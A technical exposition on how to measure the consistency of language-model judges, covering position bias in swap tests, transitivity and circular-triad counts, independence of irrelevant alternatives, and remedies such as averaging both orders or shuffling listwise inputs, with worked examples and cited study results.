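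Suppose that a judge always knows the correct answer but orders the wrong ones at random. It gives the same verdict in both display orders on the three pairs that include the correct answer and, on average, on half of the other three, so its expected asymmetry score is 75. The table shows its expected scores on every measure, along with the scores of the judge from the matrix, which lets display order decide between wrong answers. The similarity scores use Levenshtein distance and assume that the remaining options stay in the same order after a removal.

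| Measure | Random answers | Correct answer first, the rest at random | Correct answer first, the rest by display order | The five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | 49.9 | 75 | 50 | 67.1–82.8 |
| Transitivity | 59.4 | 87.5 | 100 | 89.1–96.9 |
| Similarity, correct answer removed | 44.4 | 44.4 | 100 | 49.7–65.9 |
| Similarity, another option removed | 44.4 | 66.7 | 100 | about 65–81 |
| Exact reversal (%) | 4.2 | 16.7 | 0 | 28.3–44.6 |

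The judge in the third column has coherent preferences, but its scores are not far from those of the real models. Much of the inconsistency that Zhao and colleagues measured could therefore come from forcing models to rank answers they have no preference between.

Indifference does not explain all the results, though. All five models scored higher than this judge on exact reversal, which suggests that they have a partly stable order even among wrong answers. GPT-4o also scored below 75 on asymmetry, which is lower than it should have scored if it had a clear favourite on most questions and chose at random between the other options. Its score is easier to explain if display order often decided those comparisons, as the abstract's finding of position bias implies.

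Independent evidence suggests that the order of wrong answers is not wholly arbitrary, because some are more tempting than others. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) compared the probabilities that Qwen and Llama models gave to wrong answers with how often students chose them. When the models assigned probabilities to the answer labels, the correlations were between 0.28 and 0.37, which leaves most of the variation unexplained.

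Models also often fail to reject wrong answers, even on questions they answer correctly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, took MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly in every display order and asked it about each option separately. Llama 3 70B accepted the correct answer 97.2% of the time but rejected wrong answers only 41.7% of the time. For GPT-4o, the figures were 95.1% and 73.0%. The researchers suggest that models may pick the least incorrect option without regarding it as the only correct one. This result is consistent with a graded preference, but it does not show that the model would rank the wrong answers in the same order twice.

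A single verdict at temperature zero does not show how strong a preference is. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) therefore uses two standards. The lenient one requires each choice to agree with a single order at least half the time, and the strict one at least 90% of the time. A judge that is nearly indifferent between two options can meet the lenient standard but fail the strict one. Another remedy is to let the judge declare a tie, although it may then use ties to avoid difficult comparisons.

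### Removing the correct answer

The lower similarity after removing the correct answer does not by itself show that this option strongly affects how models rank the others. The judge that orders wrong answers at random shows the same pattern, scoring 44.4 when the correct answer is missing and 66.7 when another option is, although the removed option has no influence on how it ranks the rest. Removing the correct answer leaves three pairs of wrong answers, which the judge orders at random, while removing a wrong answer leaves only one such pair.

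A fairer test would compare how often the same two wrong answers switch order after the correct answer is removed with how often they switch after the third wrong answer is removed. Asking for the full ranking several times without removing anything would show how much the order changes by itself. Repetition reveals little at temperature zero, so the tester would need a higher temperature or different display orders.

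Treating the correct answer as an irrelevant alternative is also a problem. IIA formally applies to any third option, however good it is, but removing the correct answer changes the task, because none of the remaining options is right. As with the diner who switches from salmon to steak, the remaining options are the same, but the judge has different information about what it is choosing from.

Models often indicate that the correct option is missing when they are given a way to do so. Wang, Zhao and colleagues replaced the correct option with meaningless text and told models that they could respond "no answer". GPT-4o gave that response to 59.5% of the MMLU questions that it had previously answered correctly in every display order.

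Newer models behave similarly. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option and let models abstain, with a penalty for choosing any remaining option. They first excluded questions where another option might still count as correct. On 340 MMLU questions from several subjects, GPT-5-mini abstained 53.5% of the time, although it had answered 94.0% correctly with all options present. On a separate set of 1,118 mathematics questions, GPT-5 abstained 88.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 79.3%.

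Neither experiment measured whether the order of the wrong answers changed, so neither directly explains the IIA scores. But they show that a forced ranking without the correct answer often requires a model to order options it would otherwise reject. A violation in that case is weaker evidence of incoherence than one that follows the removal of an obviously poor option.

Some options also refer to the others. "None of the above" is false when the list contains the correct answer and becomes true when a tester removes that answer. A judge that then moves this option from last place to first has understood the question, but an IIA test counts the move as an error. A tester can avoid the problem by excluding such questions.

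### What the transitivity score counts

A transitivity score of 89.1 does not mean that 89.1% of triads are free of cycles, or that 89.1% of questions produce a strict total order. Linial and Morgenstern (2014), in *On the number of 4-cycles in a tournament*, distinguish four patterns that forced verdicts on four options can form. The table gives each pattern's share when every verdict is random, as a baseline for interpreting the score. A chain is a pair of verdicts a ≻ b and b ≻ c, and it closes if the judge also prefers a to c.

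| Pattern | Share of random cases | Circular triads, out of 4 | Chains that close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict total order | 37.5% | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| One option beats the rest, which form a cycle | 12.5% | 1 | 3 of 6 |
| One option loses to the rest, which form a cycle | 12.5% | 1 | 3 of 6 |
| All four options form a cycle | 37.5% | 2 | 2 of 8 |

The number of chains varies because a circular triad contains three of them and any other triad only one, as *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (2022) explains. None of the three chains in a circular triad closes. Averaging the last column over random cases gives

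0.375 × 100 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.375 × 25 = 59.4,

which is the baseline that Zhao and colleagues report. The match suggests that their score is the percentage of chains that close, calculated for each set of six verdicts and then averaged.

The same random verdicts score quite differently on other measures, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it. On average, 75% of triads are not circular, but only 37.5% of sets form a strict total order. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard coefficient of consistency, which compares the number of circular triads with the largest possible number. On its scale from 0 to 100, these random verdicts would average 50.

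If this reading of the score is right, it can be used to estimate the share of triads that are circular. A set with one circular triad loses 50 points, and a set with two loses 75. GPT-4o scored 89.1, which is 10.9 points below the maximum, so between 14.5% and 21.8% of its sets contain a cycle, and between 5.5% and 7.3% of its triads are circular. The best model scored 96.9, which means only about 2% of its triads are circular.

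"Poor transitivity" is a harsh description of these rates. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found a violation rate of 4.7% when GPT-4o judged long answers to questions, and interpreted this as strong internal consistency. The tasks differ, but the rates are similar enough to show that the disagreement is largely about what counts as good. A developer who needs a complete order may care more about the share of sets with a cycle, which is several times higher than the share of circular triads.

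### How position bias can raise transitivity

Computing transitivity separately for the two triangles keeps failed swaps out of the score, but position bias can then inflate it. In the matrix above, the verdicts above the diagonal give the order A, B, C, D, and those below it give A, D, C, B. Both are strict total orders, so the judge gets a perfect transitivity score even though it has no preference among B, C and D. A judge that decided those comparisons at random would average 87.5. Position bias therefore adds 12.5 points to the transitivity score and lowers the asymmetry score from 75 to 50.

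Partial position bias can also have the opposite effect. The judge that added a bonus to the first option produced a cycle in one display order but not in the other. In such cases the scores of the two triangles should differ, so reporting both could help reveal the bias. This would not always work, because both triangles in the matrix score 100.

The original order of the answer options in MMLU is not neutral either. Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, found that more than 95% of questions list their options in a logical order, such as 0, 1, 2, 3. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 80.3% of questions correctly in the original order, and 75.3% correctly both in that order and after a shuffle. Some decline is likely on this measure, because a question counts only if the model gets it right twice.

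When the options are numbers in ascending order, a judge that prefers smaller numbers and one that prefers the first option give identical verdicts. Both get perfect transitivity scores in either order. Only the swap test distinguishes them, because the judge that prefers smaller numbers keeps its verdicts when the order is reversed, while the other reverses all of its verdicts. A transitivity score from a fixed display order therefore needs to be reported with an asymmetry score.

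If a tester instead records a tie wherever the verdict changes with the display order, the matrix gives a coherent weak order, with A above B, C and D, but the same 12 verdicts score only 50 on asymmetry.

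## Experiments that change the order in which options are shown

In a swap test, a verdict flips if the judge names A in one display order and B in the other. The five models that Zhao and colleagues tested flipped on 17% to 33% of pairs.

A flip rate depends on what the tester counts as the same verdict. *CompareDR* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to compare research reports on a five-level scale that included a tie, and collected 6,783 pairs of verdicts, one for each order. The winner reversed in 6.5% of the pairs. In another 2.4%, a tie in one order became a win in the other, and including these raises the flip rate to 8.9%. Counting any change of level as a flip gives 23.9%.

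### Noise and position bias

A judge can flip because its answers are partly random, or because the position of an option affects its verdict. Suppose first that position has no effect, so that the judge picks A with probability p in either order, and that the two answers are independent. It flips if it picks A and then B, or B and then A. Each has probability p(1 − p), so the flip rate is

2p(1 − p).

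This rate is largest when p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2. A judge that picks A 82% of the time flips on 30% of attempts even without position bias. Noise alone cannot push the expected rate above 1/2, either on a single pair or on average over many pairs. A rate clearly above 1/2 therefore shows that position matters.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) applied this limit to four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Models from all four families answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared all six pairs of answers to each prompt in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. The judges reversed their verdicts on 55.4% of the swapped pairs. Gemma reversed on 78.8%, Yi on 53.4%, Llama on 47.3% and Qwen on 42.1%.

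Gemma's flip rate is far above the limit. Yi's is only just above it, given a margin of error of about 3 points on its 1,164 pairs. Llama's and Qwen's are below it, and Awuni and colleagues point out that it is impossible to tell from these rates alone whether the flips come from noise or a mild position bias.

The direction of the flips tells us more. A judge that flips has either picked the first-shown option both times or the second-shown option both times. Noise produces these two patterns equally often. On a pair without a flip, the judge picks the first-shown option once and the second-shown option once. The overall share of verdicts that go to the first option is therefore

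1/2 + (always-first − always-second)/2,

where the two terms in brackets are shares of all pairs. In the panel of Awuni and colleagues, the first option won 77.8% of the time, so always-first pairs outnumbered always-second pairs by about 56 percentage points. That is practically the whole flip rate of 55.4%. The estimate is approximate because judges declared a few ties, but it means that nearly every reversal favoured the first option. It leaves little room for noise as the main cause, even for Llama and Qwen.

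The content of the answers must also have influenced the verdicts. A judge that ignored content and picked the first answer with probability q would flip with probability q² + (1 − q)². A panel of such judges with an average q of 0.778 would flip at least 65% of the time, more often than this panel did. Only Gemma comes close to ignoring content, with a flip rate that corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

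The limit of 1/2 rises to 2/3 if the judge may declare ties and the tester counts any change of verdict as a flip, because a judge picking at random among three equally likely verdicts would change its verdict two-thirds of the time. *mimeo* (2026) therefore warns against comparing a judge's consistency with 0.5 when ties are allowed. Feng and colleagues allowed ties and tested three small models on 1,120 pairs. Llama-3-8B changed its verdict on 76.2% of them, which is above the higher limit, while Qwen3-4B (44.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (25.3%) were below it. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, reports rates for GPT-5.4 between 12.7% and 51.6% when the advertising was labelled, depending on which aspect of the answers the model compared. The 51.6% does not prove position bias, because this test also allowed ties.

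### A model with a bonus for the first option

Most judges respond to both content and position. A simple extension of the Bradley–Terry model gives the first-shown option a bonus β. If A's score is higher than B's by g, the judge picks A with probability

- 1 / (1 + e^−(g + β)) when A comes first
- 1 / (1 + e^−(g − β)) when A comes second.

If β = 1 and two options have equal scores, the judge picks whichever comes first 73.1% of the time. When the pair is shown in both orders, the judge picks the first-listed option both times with probability 0.731² = 0.534 and the second-listed option both times with probability 0.269² = 0.072, so its preference flips about 61% of the time.

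Now suppose A is better by 3. The judge picks A 98.2% of the time when A comes first and 88.1% when it comes second. It picks the first option in both orders with probability 0.982 × 0.119 = 0.117, and the second option in both with probability 0.018 × 0.881 = 0.016, so the flip rate is about 13%.

| Score gap | Flip rate without a bonus (%) | Flip rate with β = 1 (%) | Always first (%) | Always second (%) |
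|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 60.7 | 53.4 | 7.2 |
| 1 | 39.3 | 50.0 | 44.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 29.1 | 25.6 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 1.6 |

The bias is the same in every row, but the flip rate falls from 61% to 13%. The flip rate depends heavily on how close the options are, so a judge with a substantial bias can have a flip rate well below 50% if most of its pairs are easy. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found the same pattern in real judges, with position bias mostly on close pairs. In this model, the ratio of always-first to always-second flips is a better measure of the bias because it equals e^(2β), or about 7.4, in every row.

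If the judge's probabilities are available, showing a single pair in both orders is enough to separate preference from position bias. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *BayesJudge* for a model of the same kind. The log-odds of picking A are g + β when A comes first and g − β when it comes second, where g is the preference for A and β is the bias toward the first option. Half the sum of the two log-odds is therefore g, and half their difference is β. For example, if the judge picks A with probability 0.88 when A comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, the log-odds are about 2 and 0, so g and β are both about 1. With only the first probability, a tester could not tell whether the log-odds of 2 came from preference, bias or both.

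### Why the same order has to be repeated

When the tester sees only verdicts, a flip rate needs a baseline: how often the judge contradicts itself when nothing changes. Let p₁ be the probability of picking A when A comes first, and p₂ the probability when A comes second. Two answers in the same order differ with probability 2p₁(1 − p₁) or 2p₂(1 − p₂). Subtracting the average of these two rates from the flip rate under swapping leaves

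(p₁ − p₂)².

For the tied pair with β = 1, the judge's two answers differ 39.3% of the time when the order is repeated and 60.7% of the time when it is swapped, so position adds 21.4 percentage points. For the pair with a gap of 3, the rates are 12.3% and 13.3%, so position adds only 1 point. A tester who skipped the repeats could wrongly attribute the whole 13.3% to position.

Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test on recent models in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. The study centres on JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. JEV and the other judges compared 1,500 pairs from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench, a harder benchmark of factual knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, with every pair shown in both orders. The researchers also repeated 48 requests, twice unchanged and once with the instructions reworded. The table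 shows results for six of the judges.

| Judge | Flips, RewardBench (%) | Flips, JudgeBench (%) | Always first / always second, JudgeBench pairs | Verdicts changed on identical repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8.7 | 28.3 | 83 / 16 | 0 of 96 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.4 | 24.6 | 9 / 77 | 3 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 12.9 | 8 / 37 | 1 of 96 |
| JEV | 3.7 | 11.1 | 14 / 25 | 0 of 96 |
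| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4 | 8.7 | 14 / 16 | 2 of 96 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1 / 2 | 0 of 96 |

Random variation between identical requests explains few of these flips. The baseline for that variation is rough because it rests on only 48 examples, but a larger comparison for JEV is consistent with it. When Li and colleagues collected JEV's JudgeBench verdicts a second time, 7 of the 350 had changed, while swapping the order of the options changed 39.

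The flips also have different causes in different judges. GPT-4.1 mini favours the first option and both Gemini models favour the second. Claude Sonnet 5 favours neither position, although it flips on one hard pair in twelve. JEV leans only slightly towards the second option, and rewording the instructions changed 4 of its 48 verdicts. Some of its flips may therefore come from sensitivity to any change in the prompt, including display order. Repeating identical requests cannot reveal this sensitivity, so a test at low temperature needs reworded prompts as a second control.

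Newer judges also change their preferences when the order is reversed. *CodeHOI* (2026), which presents a system that generates animations of hands handling objects, had four models compare 120 pairs of animations in both orders. GPT-6 Astra changed its preference on 11.7% of pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol on 15.8%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 16.7% and Claude Opus 5.5 on 20.0%. A low rate on one task doesn't guarantee a low rate on another, since GPT-6 Astra had changed its preference on less than 1% of pairs in JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct.

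### From pairs to lists

Two options can be shown in only two orders, but 5 options can be shown in 120 and 25 options in about 10²⁵, so people testing listwise judges have to choose a few orders to try.

Researchers can rotate the list so that every option appears once in every position. Li and colleagues did this with 100 prompts that had four answers each, and JEV picked the same answer in all four rotations for 87 of them. By comparison, 99 of 100 picks stayed the same when JEV saw the original order again four days later. Rotation balances the position of each option but not which of two options comes first. Two adjacent options in a list of four keep their relative order in three of the four rotations. Adding the reverse of each rotation would balance both.

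Another choice is to shuffle the options at random. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave language models a user's history and a set of films or books to rerank for that user. They tested Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on MovieLens-32M and Amazon Books, with 20 random shuffles of each set. They read the rankings from the models' token probabilities, so the same input always gave the same ranking and all variation came from the shuffling.

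Their measures start from q(i,j), the share of shuffles in which the model ranks option i above option j.

**Pairwise preference instability** asks whether the order of two options depends on where they appear. Bito and colleagues divide the input list into regions, such as head, middle and tail, and compute q(i,j) separately for each combination of regions. The instability of a pair is the difference between the extremes,

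PPI(i,j) = max q(i,j | regions) − min q(i,j | regions),

and the overall score is the average over all pairs. If a model puts a film above another in every shuffle where the film appears in the head and the other in the tail, but in only 40% of shuffles where they are the other way round, the pair scores at least 0.6.

This measure can overstate the effect of position. Three regions give nine combinations, so 20 shuffles leave only about two observations for each. A pair that changed order in just 2 of 20 shuffles, for reasons unrelated to region, would usually score a third or more.

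**Global preference inconsistency** is the distance to the best-fitting ranking. For a candidate ranking σ, add up over all pairs the share of shuffles that contradict it:

D(σ) = Σ [1 − q(i,j)], over all pairs in which σ puts i above j.

The score is the lowest D found, divided by the number of pairs. There are too many possible rankings of 25 options to check them all, so Bito and colleagues first rank the options by average win rate, then swap pairs until no swap improves the fit.

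Suppose a model ranks A above B in 80% of shuffles, B above C in 70% and A above C in 60%. The best-fitting ranking is A, B, C, and the score is (0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3 = 0.3. The score is above zero even though the majority preferences contain no cycle, because it measures all disagreement with a single ranking, including but not limited to disagreement caused by cycles.

**Agreement between outputs** is the average Kendall's τ between the rankings from different shuffles. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It equals 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

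The three measures gave the same order of methods in every setting, partly because they are mathematically related. Two shuffles disagree about a pair with probability close to 2q(1 − q), the expression from the swap test, so τ depends on the same shares as the distance to the best ranking. Bito and colleagues say that the measures are not statistically independent.

### Good recommendations from inconsistent rankings

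Bito and colleagues compared plain ranking with three remedies. Bootstrapping ranks three shuffled copies of the list and combines them with a Borda count, which adds up points awarded by rank. SGS has the model pick the best option, removes it, shuffles the rest and repeats. STELLA measures how a model's choices depend on position, then uses this to update an estimate of which option is best over several shuffles. The table gives the results for Llama on MovieLens with 25 options. The hit rate is how often the top five include a film the user later chose. The fifth column converts τ into the share of pairs that two shuffles rank differently.

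| Method | Hit rate | Pairwise instability | Global inconsistency | Pairs ranked differently (τ) | Model runs per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ranking | 0.556 | 0.478 | 0.115 | 18% (0.64) | 1 |
| Bootstrapping | 0.548 | 0.299 | 0.083 | 13% (0.75) | 3 |
| STELLA | 0.592 | 0.833 | 0.365 | 44% (0.12) | up to 10, after calibration |
| SGS | 0.563 | 0.197 | 0.059 | 9% (0.83) | 25 |

STELLA had the best hit rate and the least consistent rankings for all three models on both datasets. Its τ was never above 0.13, compared with 0.58 to 0.70 for plain ranking and 0.76 to 0.83 for SGS.

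A method can find good options without ranking consistently because the hit rate depends only on the top five, while τ gives equal weight to all 300 pairs. STELLA updates its estimate using only the option the model ranks first, which may provide little information about the order of the others. The hit rate is also an undemanding test on Amazon Books, where choosing five of the 25 options at random would include a given relevant book 20% of the time. All methods scored between 21% and 26%.

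STELLA also looked unbiased on a common check that Bito and colleagues call exposure, the share of cases in which an option shown at a given position ends up in the top five. If position has no effect, exposure should be 5/25 = 20% for every position. In plain rankings by Llama on MovieLens, options shown early reached the top five less often than those shown late. STELLA and SGS both made exposure much more even across positions.

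Flat exposure does not imply consistency. A model that ranked options at random would give every position the same exposure, but its rankings would be unrelated. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used a similar check on 15,000 rankings of five answers. The answer in each position was ranked first between 17.9% and 22.4% of the time, close to the expected 20%. This rules out a strong average preference for one position, but individual rankings could still change with the order. The same limitation applies to pairs, as Claude Sonnet 5's balanced flips show.

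### Averaging both orders

The most common remedy for pairs is to show each pair in both orders and average the two probabilities of picking A, which doubles the number of calls. In the bonus model, this average is above 1/2 exactly when A has the higher score, however large the bonus is. But it understates large preferences: for a score gap of 3 and β = 1, the average is 0.931, which corresponds to a gap of 2.6.

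Averaging over the two orders hides why a judge is undecided. A judge that prefers one position can give A a probability of 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other, which averages to 0.5. An indifferent judge that gives 0.5 in both orders has the same average. Reporting the difference between the orders distinguishes the two cases. *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents, does this with scores, separating the part of the score difference that remains when the options are swapped from the part that does not.

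Averaging over both orders improves accuracy less than one might expect. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) explains that when a pair has a correct answer, a judge that flips is right in exactly one of the two orders. On flipped pairs, a single verdict in a random order is therefore right half the time, the same as tossing a coin. Averaging can do better only if it uses the judge's confidence. Among the 18 judges that Li and colleagues tested in both orders, averaging raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 0.2 points and JEV's by 0.8. After correction for multiple tests, only Gemini 3 Flash gained significantly, by 6.1 points on a set of 270 JudgeBench pairs.

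The more reliable benefit is knowing which verdicts to trust. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance that a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 0.82 to 0.91. This judge was often confident in verdicts that it flipped, having given the original verdict a probability of at least 0.9 in 40 of its 77 flips.

For judges that flip mainly when their confidence is low, asking again only in those cases takes fewer calls. JEV's confidence was below 0.9 on 557 of the 1,850 pairs, including 92 of the 95 pairs on which it flipped. Rechecking only these 557 pairs would add 30% to the number of calls, compared with 100% for rechecking every pair. The same rule would miss about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's flips.

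The remedy that needs the least compute is to randomize the display order for each pair and ask the judge once. The bias then favours neither system on average over many comparisons, which may be enough for a leaderboard. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) similarly finds that randomly shuffling the items in a scoring rubric is sufficient when the only aim is a better correlation. However, individual verdicts can still depend on the order drawn, and the tester can't tell which ones do.

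### Turning flips into ties

A tester who has only verdicts can record a tie whenever swapping the two answers changes the verdict. This also takes two calls per pair, and it suits judges that rarely declare ties themselves. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) compared answers that followed their instructions equally well but differed in style. Four open-weight judges declared a tie on only 2% to 7% of pairs, although they gave the two answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time when rating them separately.

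Calling a tie whenever the verdict flips with the order can leave many comparisons undecided. In *WARP* (2026), 46% of comparisons ended in ties with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, and up to 71% with DeepSeek v3.2. The rule can also discard correct verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it improved Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4.7 points overall, but lowered every model's score by 3 to 13 points on the adversarial pairs of the LLMBar benchmark. The loss depends on how the tester scores a tie. Giving half a point matches the average score of a single verdict on flipped pairs, while giving zero counts every flip as an error.

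Position bias can also hide other biases by turning a judge's biased verdicts into ties, which makes the judge look fairer than it is. Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour answers from their own model family. When they counted each flip as half a win for each side, judges gave their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than other families. On the pairs without a flip, the difference was 21.1 points. The researchers do not treat the higher number as a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a selected group that includes many more of Qwen's verdicts than Gemma's.

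A verdict can also be consistent without reflecting a preference. In the bonus model with β = 1, a judge names the same winner in both orders 39% of the time even when the options are equally good. Repeating each order several times would show which of these verdicts are stable, but it would require even more calls.

### Combining shuffled lists

For lists, the number of runs needed depends on how much consistency the tester wants. In the MovieLens experiment, three shuffles reduced disagreement from 18% to 13% of pairs. SGS reduced it to 9% but needed 25 runs in sequence. STELLA needs up to ten runs per list, and it must first be calibrated. With 150 calibration sets, 25 positions and five repeats, calibration can take 18,750 runs before the first real ranking.

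A combined ranking looks equally definite however much the separate rankings disagreed. The shares q(i,j) would show the disagreement, and they can be calculated from the existing shuffled rankings.

Shuffling can also discard useful information. Search engines usually pass their results to a language model with the most promising passages first, so a model that favours early passages benefits when those passages are better. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared this order with a random one in *LLM-based Listwise Reranking under the Effect of Positional Bias*. On a standard measure of ranking quality from 0 to 100, averaged over several search datasets, shuffling lowered the score of the reranking model RankZephyr from 51.1 to 49.8 and that of a model called First from 51.6 to 49.8.

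Qiao and colleagues trace the bias partly to training data in which relevant passages tend to come early, and partly to model architecture, which often gives less attention to distant text. To reduce it, they train on lists in which each passage appears in many positions, and adjust the training objective for the remaining imbalance. Their model scored 52.4 in the original order and 52.0 after shuffling, without extra runs for each list. It ranked worse than RankZephyr when the relevant passage was among the first three, because it no longer gained from a favourable position.

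## Round-robin comparisons and the counting of cycles

A judge that gives the same verdict in both display orders can still contradict itself across pairs, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. To look for such cycles, a tester has the judge compare every option with every other, as in a round-robin sports league.

### Tournaments and circular triads

If the judge gives one forced verdict on each pair, the results form what graph theorists call a tournament, with a point for each option and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each pair. The table shows an invented tournament of five answers, where 1 means that the answer in the row beat the answer in the column.

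| | A | B | C | D | E | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

A beat all the others. B beat C, C beat E, and E beat B, so these three answers form a circular triad. So do B, D and E. There is also a longer cycle, in which B beat C, C beat D, D beat E, and E beat B.

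A tournament contains a cycle exactly when it contains a circular triad, which is a cycle of three options. Suppose the shortest cycle has four or more options, so that w beats x, x beats y, y beats z, and so on until the last option beats w. The judge has also compared w and y. If y won, then w, x and y form a circular triad. If w won, removing x leaves a cycle that goes directly from w to y. Both cases give a shorter cycle, which is a contradiction, so the shortest cycle must have three options.

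To rule out cycles, a tester with a verdict on every pair needs to check only triads. If no triad is circular, the verdicts form a strict total order, and the n options have n − 1, n − 2, ..., 1 and 0 wins.

### The number of circular triads

The win counts alone give the number of circular triads. In any other triad, exactly one option beats the other two. An option with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of options that it beat. Adding these up gives the number of triads that are not circular, so the number that are is

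d = C(n,3) − Σ C(sᵢ,2),

where C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the number of triads and C(sᵢ,2) = sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published this count in 1940. In the example, the wins are 4, 2, 2, 1 and 1, so

d = 10 − (6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2.

The number of cyclic triads, d, is largest when the options share the wins as equally as possible. For n options, the maximum, d_max, is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even, which gives 5 for five options. Kendall and Babington Smith's coefficient of consistence is 1 − d/d_max, so it is 1 for a strict total order and 0 for a tournament with the most cyclic triads. In the example, d is 2, so the coefficient is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6.

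A coefficient of 0.6 is close to chance. Random verdicts make a quarter of triads circular on average, which is 2.5 out of 10 for five options and gives a coefficient of 0.5. Of the 1,024 possible tournaments with five options, 480 have two circular triads or fewer, so a judge choosing at random would do at least as well as the example 47% of the time. Testers therefore need many questions or more options to distinguish a judge from chance. The average coefficient for random verdicts falls as options are added, reaching 0.14 for 20 options, so coefficients from tests with different numbers of options are not comparable.

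### Other measures of the same verdicts

Another measure is the smallest number of verdicts the tester would have to reverse to get a strict total order. In the example, it is 1, because reversing E's win over B leaves the order A, B, C, D, E.

This measure treats every reversal equally, while the triad count gives more weight to reversals between options that are far apart in the order. If a judge follows a perfect order except on one pair, and the two options are k places apart, the exception creates k − 1 circular triads. With 20 options, a single win of the worst over the best creates 18. Reversing two neighbours creates none, because the result is another perfect order. The triad count is also much easier to compute for large sets, where finding the fewest reversals is hard.

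*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measures the share of K-option subsets that contain no cycle, using a random sample of up to 1,000 subsets. The result depends heavily on K, as the example shows.

| Measure | Example | Average for random verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Circular triads, out of 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Coefficient of consistence | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Verdicts to reverse, out of 10 | 1 | 1.3 |
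| Subsets of 3 without a cycle | 80% | 75% |
| Subsets of 4 without a cycle | 40% | 37.5% |
| Subsets of 5 without a cycle | 0% | 11.7% |

The share falls because K options allow 2^(K(K−1)/2) sets of verdicts, of which only K! are strict total orders. Liu and colleagues give the number of possible sets as 2^K, but this cannot be right because for K = 5 it gives 32, fewer than the 120 strict total orders.

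They tested ten models with K = 5. When the models compared summaries for coherence without writing out any reasoning, between 82.5% and 96.2% of subsets had no cycle, compared with the 11.7% expected by chance. Mistral-7B scored 95.1% but gave the same verdict in both display orders on only 59.9% of pairs, so a high score did not imply a stable preference. Position bias may have made its verdicts look more transitive, as with the judge that copies the display order.

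The choice of measure also affects how serious the problem appears. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, with each pair judged three times. When the models judged coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triads were circular, but between a third and a half of the documents had at least one circular triad.

Gupta and Kumar conclude that the low averages hide a minority of documents on which the judges are unreliable. The evidence for this is stronger for Mistral Small than for Llama-3.1-70B. Each document's eight summaries form 56 triads, so even rare cycles affect many documents. If 0.8% of triads were circular and they were spread independently, 36% of documents would have at least one, close to the 33% observed for Llama-3.1-70B. At Mistral Small's rate of 4.1%, 90% of documents would have at least one, but only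 50% did. Its cycles were therefore concentrated in fewer documents, although some clustering is inevitable because one odd verdict can create several circular triads.

Mistral Small's worst document had 17 circular triads, or 30.4% of all triads. This percentage understates the inconsistency, because eight options allow at most 20 circular triads and random verdicts would produce 14 on average. The coefficient of consistence for this document is only 0.15.

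Reversing the fewest verdicts needed to remove all cycles did not make the rankings more accurate overall. Compared with simply counting wins, it improved agreement with the human ranking of the eight systems for one judge, reduced it for another and left it unchanged for two. Each change was one pair of systems out of 28. The method has no information about which verdicts in a cycle are mistaken, so the order it produces can still be wrong.

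### Missing comparisons

The rule that every cycle implies a circular triad holds only if the judge has compared every pair. Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A, but the tester never asks it to compare A with C or B with D. The four options form a cycle, but there are no circular triads to count because every group of three includes a pair the judge hasn't compared. Liu and colleagues use a similar graph to show that their measure with K = 3 can miss a cycle that K = 4 detects.

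The missing verdicts cannot resolve the contradiction. If the judge prefers A to C, then A, C and D form a circular triad, and if it prefers C to A, then A, B and C form one. Either verdict on B and D also creates one circular triad, so completing the comparisons always produces two.

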